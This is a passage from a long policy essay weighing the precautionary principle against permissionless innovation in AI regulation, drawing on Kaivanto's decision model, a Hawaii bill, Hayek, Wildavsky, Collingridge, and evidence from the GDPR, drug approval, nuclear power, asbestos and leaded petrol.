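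*R* = (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pH*).

*R* is the expected loss from restricting the product without a test, divided by the expected loss from permitting it without one. When the two losses are similar, regulators should follow the test. As *R* falls towards zero, so does the score needed for restriction, until almost any result would lead to restriction and there is no point in waiting for the test. Kaivanto identifies this case with the weak precautionary principle. When *R* is very large, almost no result would lead to restriction, so regulators may as well permit the product at once. He identifies this case with the weak innovation principle. The two principles can't conflict over the same measure because *R* can't be both near zero and very large.

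How lopsided must the losses be? That depends on the quality of the test, which Kaivanto measures by *d′*, the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe products in standard deviations. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and regulators skip the test once fewer than 1 percent of safe products would pass it. His formula then gives these thresholds:

| Quality of the test (*d′*) | Restrict without waiting if the expected loss from permission exceeds that from restriction by a factor of |
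| --- | --- |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 4 |
| 1 | about 17 |
| 2 | about 770 |

Suppose again that a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening and would do 99 times as much harm as wrongful restriction. The expected loss from permission is then only about twice that from restriction. Regulators with no useful test should restrict, but those with even a mediocre one should look at the result before deciding. The better the test, the fewer the cases in which regulators should follow either principle regardless of the result. Kaivanto points out that people who distrust the scientists will treat *d′* as zero, so each camp will rely on its own guess about the losses and no test result will change its mind.

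The strong forms don't fit the model because their adherents treat one of the losses as infinite. For someone who thinks no benefit could justify the extinction of a species, *H* is infinite, *R* is zero and the evidence is irrelevant. If an opponent also treats lost innovation as an infinite loss, the ratio is undefined. Standard decision theory excludes infinite losses by assuming continuity, which implies a small enough chance of even a terrible loss is worth taking for some gain. Kaivanto puts ITIF's innovation principle among the strong forms, as the mirror image of Blackwelder's rule. That seems harsh, since ITIF relied on Thierer's definition, which allows restriction when someone makes a compelling case.

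The weak forms are also compatible only under limited conditions. They conflict again if "addressing" the effects on innovation, as the companies asked, means preventing all harm to it. The model needs a single value for *p*, however tentative, but informed guesses for the developer's model range from 2 to 20 percent, which could put *R* above or below 1. Regulators must also name a particular measure before they can estimate the losses from imposing it wrongly. This may be hopeless for a general-purpose model with countless uses, and Kaivanto himself concludes that supervised trials can put both principles into practice for specific applications of such models but not for the models themselves.

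He also requires any precaution to pass a cost-benefit test before regulators adopt it. Steel feared that uncertainty would paralyse decisions under a similar requirement. The two weak forms are compatible, but neither assigns the burden of proof, so they leave open who has to run the test.

### A strong form in Hawaii

In January 2024 a Democratic state senator in Hawaii introduced a bill to regulate AI by the precautionary principle. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined the principle in three parts: government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, innovators must show that an innovation does not cause harm, and any substantial possible risk requires regulation "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". The drafters seem to have taken the third part from Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, perhaps at second hand.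 The quoted phrase matches word for word his description of the version he meant to refute, though the bill adds "substantial" and drops his clause about high costs.

Under the bill, nobody could deploy an AI product in the state without submitting "affirmative proof" of its safety to a new office. The bill used a federal definition of AI broad enough to cover a spam filter. The section's heading referred to "prior written approval", but the text required only a submission and set no deadline for the office to respond. Riskier products would face a higher burden of proof, though the drafters didn't specify what proof would suffice for any product, and they left the amount of the fine blank.

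*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, took the principle to require proof that a product would never harm anyone anywhere. The words "does not cause harm" allow that reading. But the Hawaii Legislature bill also required the office to weigh the potential for harm and keep a balance with innovation, which would make little sense if products had to be perfectly safe.

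The state's chief information officer, Douglas Murdock, opposed the bill on behalf of his office in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (2024). Both Senate committees deferred it on the day of the hearing, 15 February, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). House members rewrote the companion bill, also called *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to set up a working group on AI policies and guidelines. The Senate version was reintroduced in January 2026 with the same definition and deployment rule, as the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. It failed without advancing past committee referral, according to Civil Beat's *SB 2923* (2026).

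### Weaker duties, wider claims

The version in the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is far milder. Companies that sign the code recognise that the principle is important for systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) when the available data are not yet sufficient for a complete assessment. They accept that they should therefore consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying these risks. In Manson's terms, the remedy is to look further ahead. Other parts of the code determine whether a company must then hold back a model. The code is voluntary, unlike companies' duties under the EU's AI Act.

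In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden make the much more ambitious claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their premise is that precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states without a new treaty on AI. They argue that the principle covers this threat even though experts disagree about its probability. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also draw on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that this duty, combined with the precautionary principle, extends to a threat that nobody has yet proved.

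Whether precaution is binding customary international law is disputed. Sunstein cites a 1997 article that found opinion divided, and an American official, John Graham, who in 2002 compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. International courts have since become more receptive. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. But in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret their treaty but denied that it reversed the burden of proof. The courts have given more support to a weak form of the principle than to a strong one.

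*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats the risk as generally agreed to be above zero, but almost everything carries some risk, and even the Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious damage. The survey is better evidence of a threat because it shows that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously. On the right to life, the UN's Human Rights Committee held in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats by private parties. The three lawyers could rely on that, although experts disagree about whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable.

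Even if every step holds, the weak form requires some regulatory action but doesn't specify which. A government that only required developers to report dangerous incidents could plausibly claim to have complied.

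## The argument from dispersed knowledge and trial and error

Thierer's case for experiment draws heavily on two writers who were not writing about AI. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that nobody can gather it in one place. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that societies become safer largely by making mistakes and learning from them. Thierer has named Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) as the inspiration for his own book.

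In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is valuable but soon out of date. Hayek thought it could never reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in ways that may matter. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without having it. If a source of tin dries up, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

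By 1960 he had turned this into an argument for freedom in general. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, published part of his book *The Constitution of Liberty* as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). The excerpt starts from the ignorance of even the wisest people, and adds that everyone relies on skills and habits they could not fully put into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge.

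For a new technology, the argument runs as follows:

1. Useful knowledge is dispersed among many people, and some of it is tacit, so they cannot simply send it to an authority.
2. Nobody can foresee which uses of the technology will prove valuable.
3. When people are free to try things, they find out, and others copy what works.
4. An official who must approve a use in advance has to judge it before that knowledge exists.

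Officials will therefore turn down some valuable uses, and nobody will ever find out which. That is a good reason to let people go ahead only if we add a fifth premise, that the discoveries do more good than the failures do harm. Hayek was aware of this. In the FEE excerpt he accepts "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority" and relies on what he calls a faith that freedom will do more good than harm. That faith is reasonable for most products, since a failure loses the maker some money and inconveniences the customers.

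### Who knows what

The claim that knowledge is dispersed applies well to the uses of AI. A hospital pharmacist may discover that a general-purpose model is good at spotting when two clinics have recorded the same drug under different names. No official would have thought to put that on a list of approved uses, and the pharmacist might not have bothered to apply for approval.

The argument from dispersed knowledge fits the dangers of AI less well. A developer can test whether its model is able to break into a defended network and record the result in a short report. A handful of companies hold most such results, so they are about the easiest knowledge for a central authority to obtain. Hayek himself expected the case for decentralized decisions to vary with the kind of knowledge involved. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though this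 would leave the problem of choosing the experts.

A defender of permissionless innovation can answer that developers, as Hayek's "man on the spot", still know more than any agency and so should decide. Users also find dangers that developers missed, as they did with Bing Chat, and an agency's experts might have missed them too. Both points are right, but they don't rule out a duty to disclose test results, which would give the agency that knowledge while leaving the decision to the developers. And Hayek trusted the man on the spot to know his own circumstances, but expected him to learn from prices what he needed to know about everyone else's.

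A developer can't use prices to learn about harm to strangers. Buyers pay more for tin when it becomes scarce, but if a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer and the price of the model stays the same. Hayek (1944) had already accepted the general point in *The Road to Serfdom*, using factory smoke and deforestation as examples. He thought that where the law cannot effectively charge owners for the damage they do to others, the price system fails and the authorities may have to regulate directly. He added that this was no reason to suppress competition where it works.

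Lawsuits and insurance premiums can put some of the harm back into the price, though not all of it. A better reply from Hayek's defenders is that regulators rarely know how much harm the price leaves out. In the chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* on economic policy, Hayek quotes Arthur Cecil Pigou, the economist who did most to draw attention to this kind of harm. Pigou admitted that governments seldom know enough to decide where, and how far, they could usefully interfere. This is a serious problem for taxing AI models according to the harm they do. It's less serious for a rule against helping strangers break into hospitals, because lawmakers need only know that the harm far exceeds the benefit.

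### Ignorance on both sides

If nobody can foresee a technology's valuable uses, nobody can foresee all its harmful ones either. According to the FEE excerpt, a freedom that only one man in a million will use may benefit society more than any freedom that everyone uses. But abuse by one man in a million may also do more harm than all the ordinary misuse combined. A model's users might include someone who finds a treatment for a rare disease and someone who wants to make a weapon, and not knowing what they will do gives us no reason to be confident that the benefit will outweigh the harm.

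Hayek would answer that ignorance favours permissionless innovation, because people learn much more from trying things than from forbidding them. He imagined a civilisation that allowed only experiments that accepted opinion considered promising. Its people might eventually be able to predict the results of everything they did and avoid all disappointment, but they would then stop advancing because nothing new would happen to them. His defenders can add that people imitate good discoveries and resist crimes. This is often true, but criminals also imitate each other, and software is easy to copy.

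People who can't predict particular events may still be able to predict patterns, as Hayek (1974) argued in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict the kinds of moves, but not necessarily the result, which may depend on the state of the players' muscles and attention at each moment. Similarly, an official can't predict which businesses will grow up around a model that finds flaws in software, but can predict that criminals will want to use it. The official can therefore write a rule against an obvious kind of misuse without the knowledge of particular events that a list of approved uses would require.

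In the lecture, Hayek contrasted society with the physical sciences, where a few variables often explain what happens. An AI model is like a physical system in that engineers can repeat a test on it, as they would on a bridge component. But its behaviour depends on how billions of numbers work together, which resembles the organised complexity he saw in society, where the connections between the parts matter as well as the parts. This complexity is an equally good reason to distrust officials who claim to know that an untried model is dangerous and developers who claim to know that it's safe.

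Even when people are free to try things, they tend to discover the benefits more reliably than the harms. A customer who gains from a product buys it again and tells friends, but a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. Rival companies, journalists and academics do look for hidden harms, and defenders of permissionless innovation are right to count on them to some extent. But these investigators need access to the product and often to its records.

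Whether officials must judge before the knowledge exists depends on what they are judging. Drug regulators don't have to guess whether a drug works, because companies must run trials before they get approval. Critics usually object that a trial tests only what its designers thought to test, and that ordinary use raises other questions. This is true of AI, since developers cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will type. But it is at least as good a reason to give a few hundred customers early access as to release a model to everyone at once.

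### The rules Hayek allowed

*The Freedom of the Prices*, by Makovi, says scholars have debated whether Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* attacked only command socialism or also the interventions of a welfare state. Makovi thinks Hayek's idea of the rule of law is related to his theory of prices and has implications for modern regulation.

Hayek explicitly accepted some safety rules. In 1944 he wrote that banning certain poisons, or requiring special precautions in their use, is "fully compatible with the preservation of competition" if the rule applies equally to all producers and isn't a hidden way of controlling prices or quantities. In 1960 he wrote that a free government could ban phosphorus matches, whose manufacture gave workers a disfiguring disease of the jaw, or require precautions. He thought governments should decide such questions by comparing the overall costs with the gain, and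 that no general principle could settle them conclusively.

Hayek held a strong presumption against these rules. They limit experiment, and people almost always underestimate their cost, mainly because nobody can fully count the developments they prevent, a point Thierer also stresses. But Hayek would accept a rule whose gain exceeds its costs, whereas Thierer wants a compelling case that serious harm will occur. A 5 percent chance of a disaster could therefore meet Hayek's standard, if the disaster was bad enough, without meeting Thierer's.

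Hayek even allowed some licences, provided that everyone who met the published requirements had a right to one that an independent court could enforce. He thought it desirable, for example, that only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities should sell poisons or firearms. He also accepted that officials need some discretion in emergencies, such as destroying a farmer's cattle to stop a disease from spreading, as long as a court can judge whether the general law justified their actions.

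By these standards, requiring a licence to develop frontier models isn't objectionable in principle. It would be objectionable if officials could refuse a licence because they thought the country had enough AI companies already, since Hayek singled out "local need" as a ground that licensing authorities should not use. The unexplained order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 falls short because developers had no published standard to follow. Chilson and Thierer's objection to its secrecy is closer to Hayek's position than an objection to every form of permission would be.

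### Trial without error

Wildavsky applied a similar argument to safety. *Searching for Safety* opens with "two bedrock approaches to managing risk", trial and error and trial without error, as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*. Trial without error means that nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that people who must know how everything will turn out can't do anything. They also keep the dangers they already have. A hospital that never adopts new software avoids the software's faults, but its staff keep making whatever mistakes they make with paper records.

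The same activity often creates both safety and danger, which he illustrated with jogging. Running raises the risk of a heart attack during the run, but regular runners have a lower risk overall. A rule based only on the risk during the run would forbid running and lead to more deaths.

In *Anticipation versus resilience*, a chapter of the book, Wildavsky describes two strategies. Anticipation is the attempt "by a central mind" to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. Banning a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can respond to new diseases is a source of resilience. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, an admiring account of the book, a free society lets very large numbers of people try unfamiliar things on a small scale. Some of them are harmed,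 and the rest learn of the danger before they commit themselves.

He also counted wealth as a form of protection. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, summarises the reasoning: richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often, so a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills by making them poorer. The institute campaigns against regulation and thinks that many expensive American rules fail this test. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million or every $50 million in costs, which would imply between 7 and 50 deaths from a delay that cost the economy $350 million. But a delay that costs one AI developer $350 million may cost the economy much less, because customers can buy from a rival in the meantime. The estimates are also hard to trust, partly because illness can cause poverty as well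 as result from it.

In the chapter, Wildavsky says anticipation is better than resilience only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then do it. In the case of the developer with the inconclusive test, officials know roughly what they fear and could think of several ways to prevent it, but they don't know when an attack might come or whether the model could carry one out. Based on these conditions alone, Wildavsky would presumably have let the developer release the model.

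But he had earlier given a different reason for anticipation. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagine a society whose institutions are so discredited, or whose environment is so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". This reason depends on whether society could recover from a mistake, not on how much anyone can predict. The later chapter's claim that people who fail at anticipation can always resort to resilience holds only if they can still recover.

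Wildavsky (1979) defended his thesis that having no risk is the highest risk of all in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of American Scientist dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He thought the accident had not refuted the thesis, since mistakes and accidents are part of life. The accident supports him in one way, because engineers found out what had gone wrong and the industry trained its operators better. But the industry could learn from this error largely because people had anticipated one like it and put the reactor inside a containment building, which kept in most of the radioactivity.

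Anticipation can therefore make trial and error possible, although it can also go wrong. *Searching for Safety* has a chapter on whether adding safety devices to nuclear plants makes them safer, since each device is another thing that can break or confuse the operators. *Carrying the Fire* compares Wildavsky with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power. Wildavsky shared Perrow's low opinion of forecasts but wanted society to get better at recovering, and their disagreement depends on how bad the inevitable accident would be.

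### What learning from a mistake requires

The FEE excerpt has a sentence that could serve as a motto for both men: "Man learns by the disappointment of expectations." But he doesn't always learn. People become safer after an error only if they see it, work out why it happened and do something different next time, and they must still be in a position to do so. Trial and error thus needs four conditions:

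- The error is survivable: it leaves people able to carry on and try something else.
- Someone who can act on it notices the damage before it has grown too large.
- That person can trace the damage to its cause.
- The error is correctable: people can remove the cause, or protect themselves from it, before it does much more harm.

This list is about as strict as Wildavsky's list for anticipation. A danger that nobody could predict or recover from satisfies neither list, and neither strategy is much use against it.

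Whether an error is survivable depends partly on how many people make the same one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each choose their own software, and each program has an independent 1 percent chance of a grave hidden fault. About 10 hospitals will suffer, and the others can learn from them. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model, with the same 1 percent chance of a fault. The expected number of failures is still 10, but there is now a 1 percent chance that all the hospitals fail together, leaving none to take the patients. Trial and error then no longer proceeds by small trials. Opponents of licensing can fairly point out that a licence only the largest companies can afford would leave fewer models and make this problem worse.

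Three products show how much the conditions vary: a hiring tool that wrongly marks down older applicants, a general-purpose model that customers use through the developer's online service, and a model whose weights the developer has published. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers.

| Condition | Faulty hiring tool | Model served online | Published weights |
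| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survivable | Yes for society, though some applicants suffer badly | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on what the model can do |
| Noticed | Only if someone pools the results | Often, if the developer monitors use | Less often, since the developer cannot monitor use |
| Traced | Usually, with access to the tool | Often, from the developer's records | Hard, since there are no central records |
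| Correctable | Mostly: employers can replace it and reconsider applicants | For future use, but not for what users have already taken | Only in copies whose owners accept the correction |

The hiring tool is mostly an easy case for trial and error, but its fault is hard to notice. Suppose it recommends 20 percent of younger applicants for interview and 15 percent of equally good older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group might see 20 recommendations against 15, but chance alone would produce a gap of five or more about two times in five. Someone who pooled 5,000 applicants from each group would see about 1,000 against 750, a gap that chance would practically never produce. The useful knowledge is dispersed, as Hayek said, but nobody can use it until somebody gathers it in one place and turns it into statistics. Requiring employers to report results would help people learn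 from the error without stopping anyone from trying the tool.

In the meantime, applicants are harmed by the mistakes that employers learn from. Hayek accepted that deliberate risks may bring misfortune to people as deserving as those who prosper. That is easier to accept when people choose the risks they face, as joggers do. A society that relies on trial and error therefore needs a way to compensate people harmed by risks they didn't choose, which is one reason permissionless innovation depends so heavily on the courts.

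A developer that serves its model online can change it for everyone at once, or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. This makes trial and error much more attractive than it would be for a car, which each owner has to bring in to be fixed. But withdrawing a model doesn't take back what users have already obtained from it, such as a working attack program. Thieves might also copy the weights, and the developer would then lose the control that made the release look safe. These are reasons for monitoring and good security when a model could do moderate harm, but if a single attack could be catastrophic, being able to prevent later ones is not enough.

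Published weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them. The developer can issue a corrected version, but people who want the old one will keep it, and they can often remove its safeguards by further training. Defenders of publication have a good Hayekian reply that thousands of outsiders can study the model, find faults its developer missed and adapt it to needs the developer never heard of. This outside scrutiny makes errors easier to notice, even though the developer can no longer see how people use the model. But the developer still can't fix those errors in copies that criminals hold.

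Publishing weights is not always reckless. If the worst anyone can do with a model is write spam, people will survive the mistake of publishing it and can largely correct it by improving their spam filters. General resilience like this is valuable because it doesn't depend on predicting the danger. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, for example, can recover from many attacks, whichever model the intruder used, if any. The case against publishing a model's weights gets stronger as the model becomes able to do harm that such defences could not absorb.

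### The Collingridge dilemma

The conditions also change with time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily control it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car to live.

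Both camps cite the dilemma, and each half of it supports one of them. Advocates of precaution stress that control becomes difficult later, so governments should act early. Advocates of permissionless innovation point to the royal commission's worry about dust as evidence that early regulators would regulate the wrong thing, and the rules might then prove as hard to remove as the technology. The first camp has to explain how officials will know what to control, and the second has to explain how anyone will regain control once the harm is clear.

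The hiring tool shows how an error can become harder, or even impossible, to correct even if the software stays the same. When 10 employers use the tool, they can drop it within a week. But if 10,000 employers have dismissed the staff who used to read applications, they will resist dropping it even after researchers prove that it discriminates, and some could not drop it quickly if they tried. Hospitals that depend on an online model have the same problem, because the developer can switch the model off in minutes but the hospitals cannot replace it that quickly.

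Since people cannot avoid deciding in ignorance, Collingridge wanted them to choose options they could easily reverse, and then to look actively for signs that they were wrong. This advice does not fit neatly with either permissionless innovation or the precautionary principle. For the hiring tool, it might mean that employers keep some people who can still read applications. For a frontier model, it favours serving the model online before publishing its weights, since the developer cannot withdraw them once they are published. The drawback is that outsiders must wait to study and adapt the model themselves, so the developer temporarily goes without some of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought most valuable.

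## What earlier technologies show

Advocates of permissionless innovation also argue from history. The United States left the internet largely alone in the 1990s and now leads the industry, they say, while Europe regulated and fell behind. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer credited the policies of that decade with an industry that by 2022 had over $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs. Vice President JD Vance told the European Union that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

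America's digital industry is clearly much larger than Europe's. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, rejects the usual explanation for the gap but reports that European companies make up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73 percent for American ones. Thierer's figures measure the size of the American industry, which is consistent with almost any explanation of its growth. He cited two newspaper articles when he told Congress that regulation had "devastated" Europe's digital economy.

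The EU's best-known privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in 2018, so it can't explain why Amazon (1994), Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) started in the United States rather than Europe. Europe had an earlier privacy directive from 1995, but Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that enforcement of some older privacy laws was so weak that firms could ignore them. Advocates of permissionless innovation have a better case on liability, since European websites never had protection as broad as Section 230.

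Bradford blames four other things: a fragmented European market, thin capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and immigration policies that don't attract foreign talent. Venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which also counts 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013 and 11 European ones. Language matters too, because an American start-up can reach over 300 million people in English, while the EU has 24 official languages. Public research money also helped the United States. The Pentagon paid for the internet's predecessor, and a federal grant supported the work at Stanford that became Google. But public funding can't be the whole explanation, since Berners-Lee invented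 the Web at a publicly funded laboratory in Geneva and most of the companies that got rich from it are American.

These other explanations don't fully rule out regulation as a cause. Bankruptcy law is a kind of regulation, and so are the differing national rules that fragment the European market. Investors may also avoid places whose rules they dislike, so regulation could have caused some of the shortage of capital. Light regulation probably helped the American industry, but nobody has shown by how much.

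### What a causal study would need

Two economies that differ in a dozen ways can't reveal which difference mattered. A causal study needs a rule that changed for some firms and not for similar ones, with records from before and after. Economists then usually calculate a difference in differences:

effect = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

Here *E* is the outcome for firms exposed to the rule, *U* is the outcome for unexposed firms, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the rule took effect. The method works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, and if the rule didn't affect the unexposed firms.

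The GDPR is the most studied candidate for a test of precaution because it has a clear starting date. But many firms outside Europe also had to comply, so economists struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison. It is also a weaker test than either camp tends to assume, because a firm doesn't need approval to launch a product under the GDPR. Instead, it has continuing duties, such as finding a legal ground for using personal data, and risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its global revenue. The studies therefore measure the cost of ongoing regulation, which may differ a lot from the cost of needing approval before launch.

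*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. The number of EU deals fell by 26 percent relative to American ones, and the effects were strongest for new ventures and those that relied on data. Capital moves freely across the Atlantic, however, so this figure can overstate Europe's loss. If each region had 100 deals and the law moved 13 from Europe to America, the difference in differences would be (87 − 100) − (113 − 100) = −26, although Europe lost only 13.

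The 2025 study split the effect by investor. Deals led by Americans fell by 20.63 percent, and those by European investors fell by 12.98 percent, though the European decline was not statistically significant. Jia and colleagues also found that deals combining American and European investors became more common, partly offsetting the decline. The pattern makes sense if distant investors find unfamiliar rules hardest to judge, but the study shares three authors with the earlier one, so confirmation by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

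### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) makes a larger claim, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps disappeared. Few people used these apps, which accounted for only 3.3 percent of the market.

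The apps that nobody launched may matter more. Entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent, and the share of usage that went to newly launched apps fell by 45.3 percent. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have abandoned the worst ones, and usage would have fallen much less than entry. The two fell by nearly the same percentage, which suggests that developers mostly couldn't tell, consistent with Hayek's point about unforeseeable uses. They did have some foresight, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by a little less, 40 percent. The economists' model implies that, in the long run, consumers would lose about 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

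The study has no control group, as its authors admit. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of those from six countries outside the EU. Either the law's worldwide reach or something unrelated to the law could explain that pattern. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) proposes that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps. The number of apps dropped by 116,654 on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and there was no comparable fall in Apple's store.

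Part of this response is weak because it relies on a technical requirement that Google announced in December 2017 but applied only from August 2018, and only to new apps and updates. Still, one of the economists' best pieces of evidence is that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, and a purge of apps that mishandled personal data would also explain that.

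The finding that fewer new apps entered the market is better supported. New apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's actions can't easily explain. But the number of new apps was already falling on both stores before May 2018, and in 2017 Apple had begun rejecting apps built from templates. The most direct evidence is Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had quit the business, so it understates the effect. The law very likely prevented some innovation, though perhaps much less than the headline figures indicate.

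Established websites lost visitors under the GDPR too. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and reports an average fall in weekly visits of 10.02 percent after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits.

Johnson concludes from the wider literature that the GDPR largely harmed firms but calls the evidence on innovation "more mixed". Fewer economists have measured what people gained in privacy. In one survey he cites, Polish students valued four of the new rights at €6.50 per person per month.

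*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is largely illusory. Its examples include the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed their tests later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit and presumably favoured promising ones, so much of that difference might have existed without the sandbox.

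### The price of holding back

Drug regulation comes closer to the strong form of precaution because it requires approval before sale. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic attack on the 1962 American law that required proof of a drug's effectiveness. About 40 new drugs a year had appeared before the law, and about 16 a year appeared afterwards. Using the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size, he estimated that the rate would have stayed near 40 without the law. He thought consumers gained little from the law because few ineffective drugs had reached the market before 1962, and he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

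Later work supports part of this. New drugs were already becoming rarer before 1962, so the law can't account for the whole fall. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. But Peltzman seems to have overrated the old drugs. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients were paying for these products, though Peltzman didn't count many of them as new because they were mixtures or variants of older drugs.

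Some of the harm from delays in drug approval came from slow reviews rather than the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. The companies still had to prove as much as before, but they got answers sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

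Nuclear power may be a more harmful case of wrongful restriction. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by avoiding air pollution from coal plants. Building more reactors in place of coal plants would presumably have prevented more deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less heating. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in cold weather to the higher prices, more than to the accident itself.

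It's much harder to say how many reactors regulation prevented. American construction costs rose sharply, and a 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising labour. Safety rules added to these costs, but so did poor management and a lack of standard designs. The rules also improved safety somewhat. Chernobyl's reactor lacked the full containment building that American regulators required, and its accident was far worse than the one at Three Mile Island.

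### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known evidence for precaution comes from two European Environment Agency reports, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). The first has 14 case studies, mostly of harms that governments allowed to continue long after the first credible warnings. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the damage that asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. By 1965 scientists had plausible but unproven evidence that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos then, instead of in 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

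Leaded petrol, a case in the second volume, shows what happens when the burden of proof falls on critics who can't afford the research. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. The companies suspended sales, and the government appointed a committee, which compared 252 drivers and garage workers. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to keep studying the question, which the government mostly didn't do. For about 40 years the industry paid for most of the research, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, insisted that critics prove actual harm. Meanwhile, lead was damaging children's brains. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

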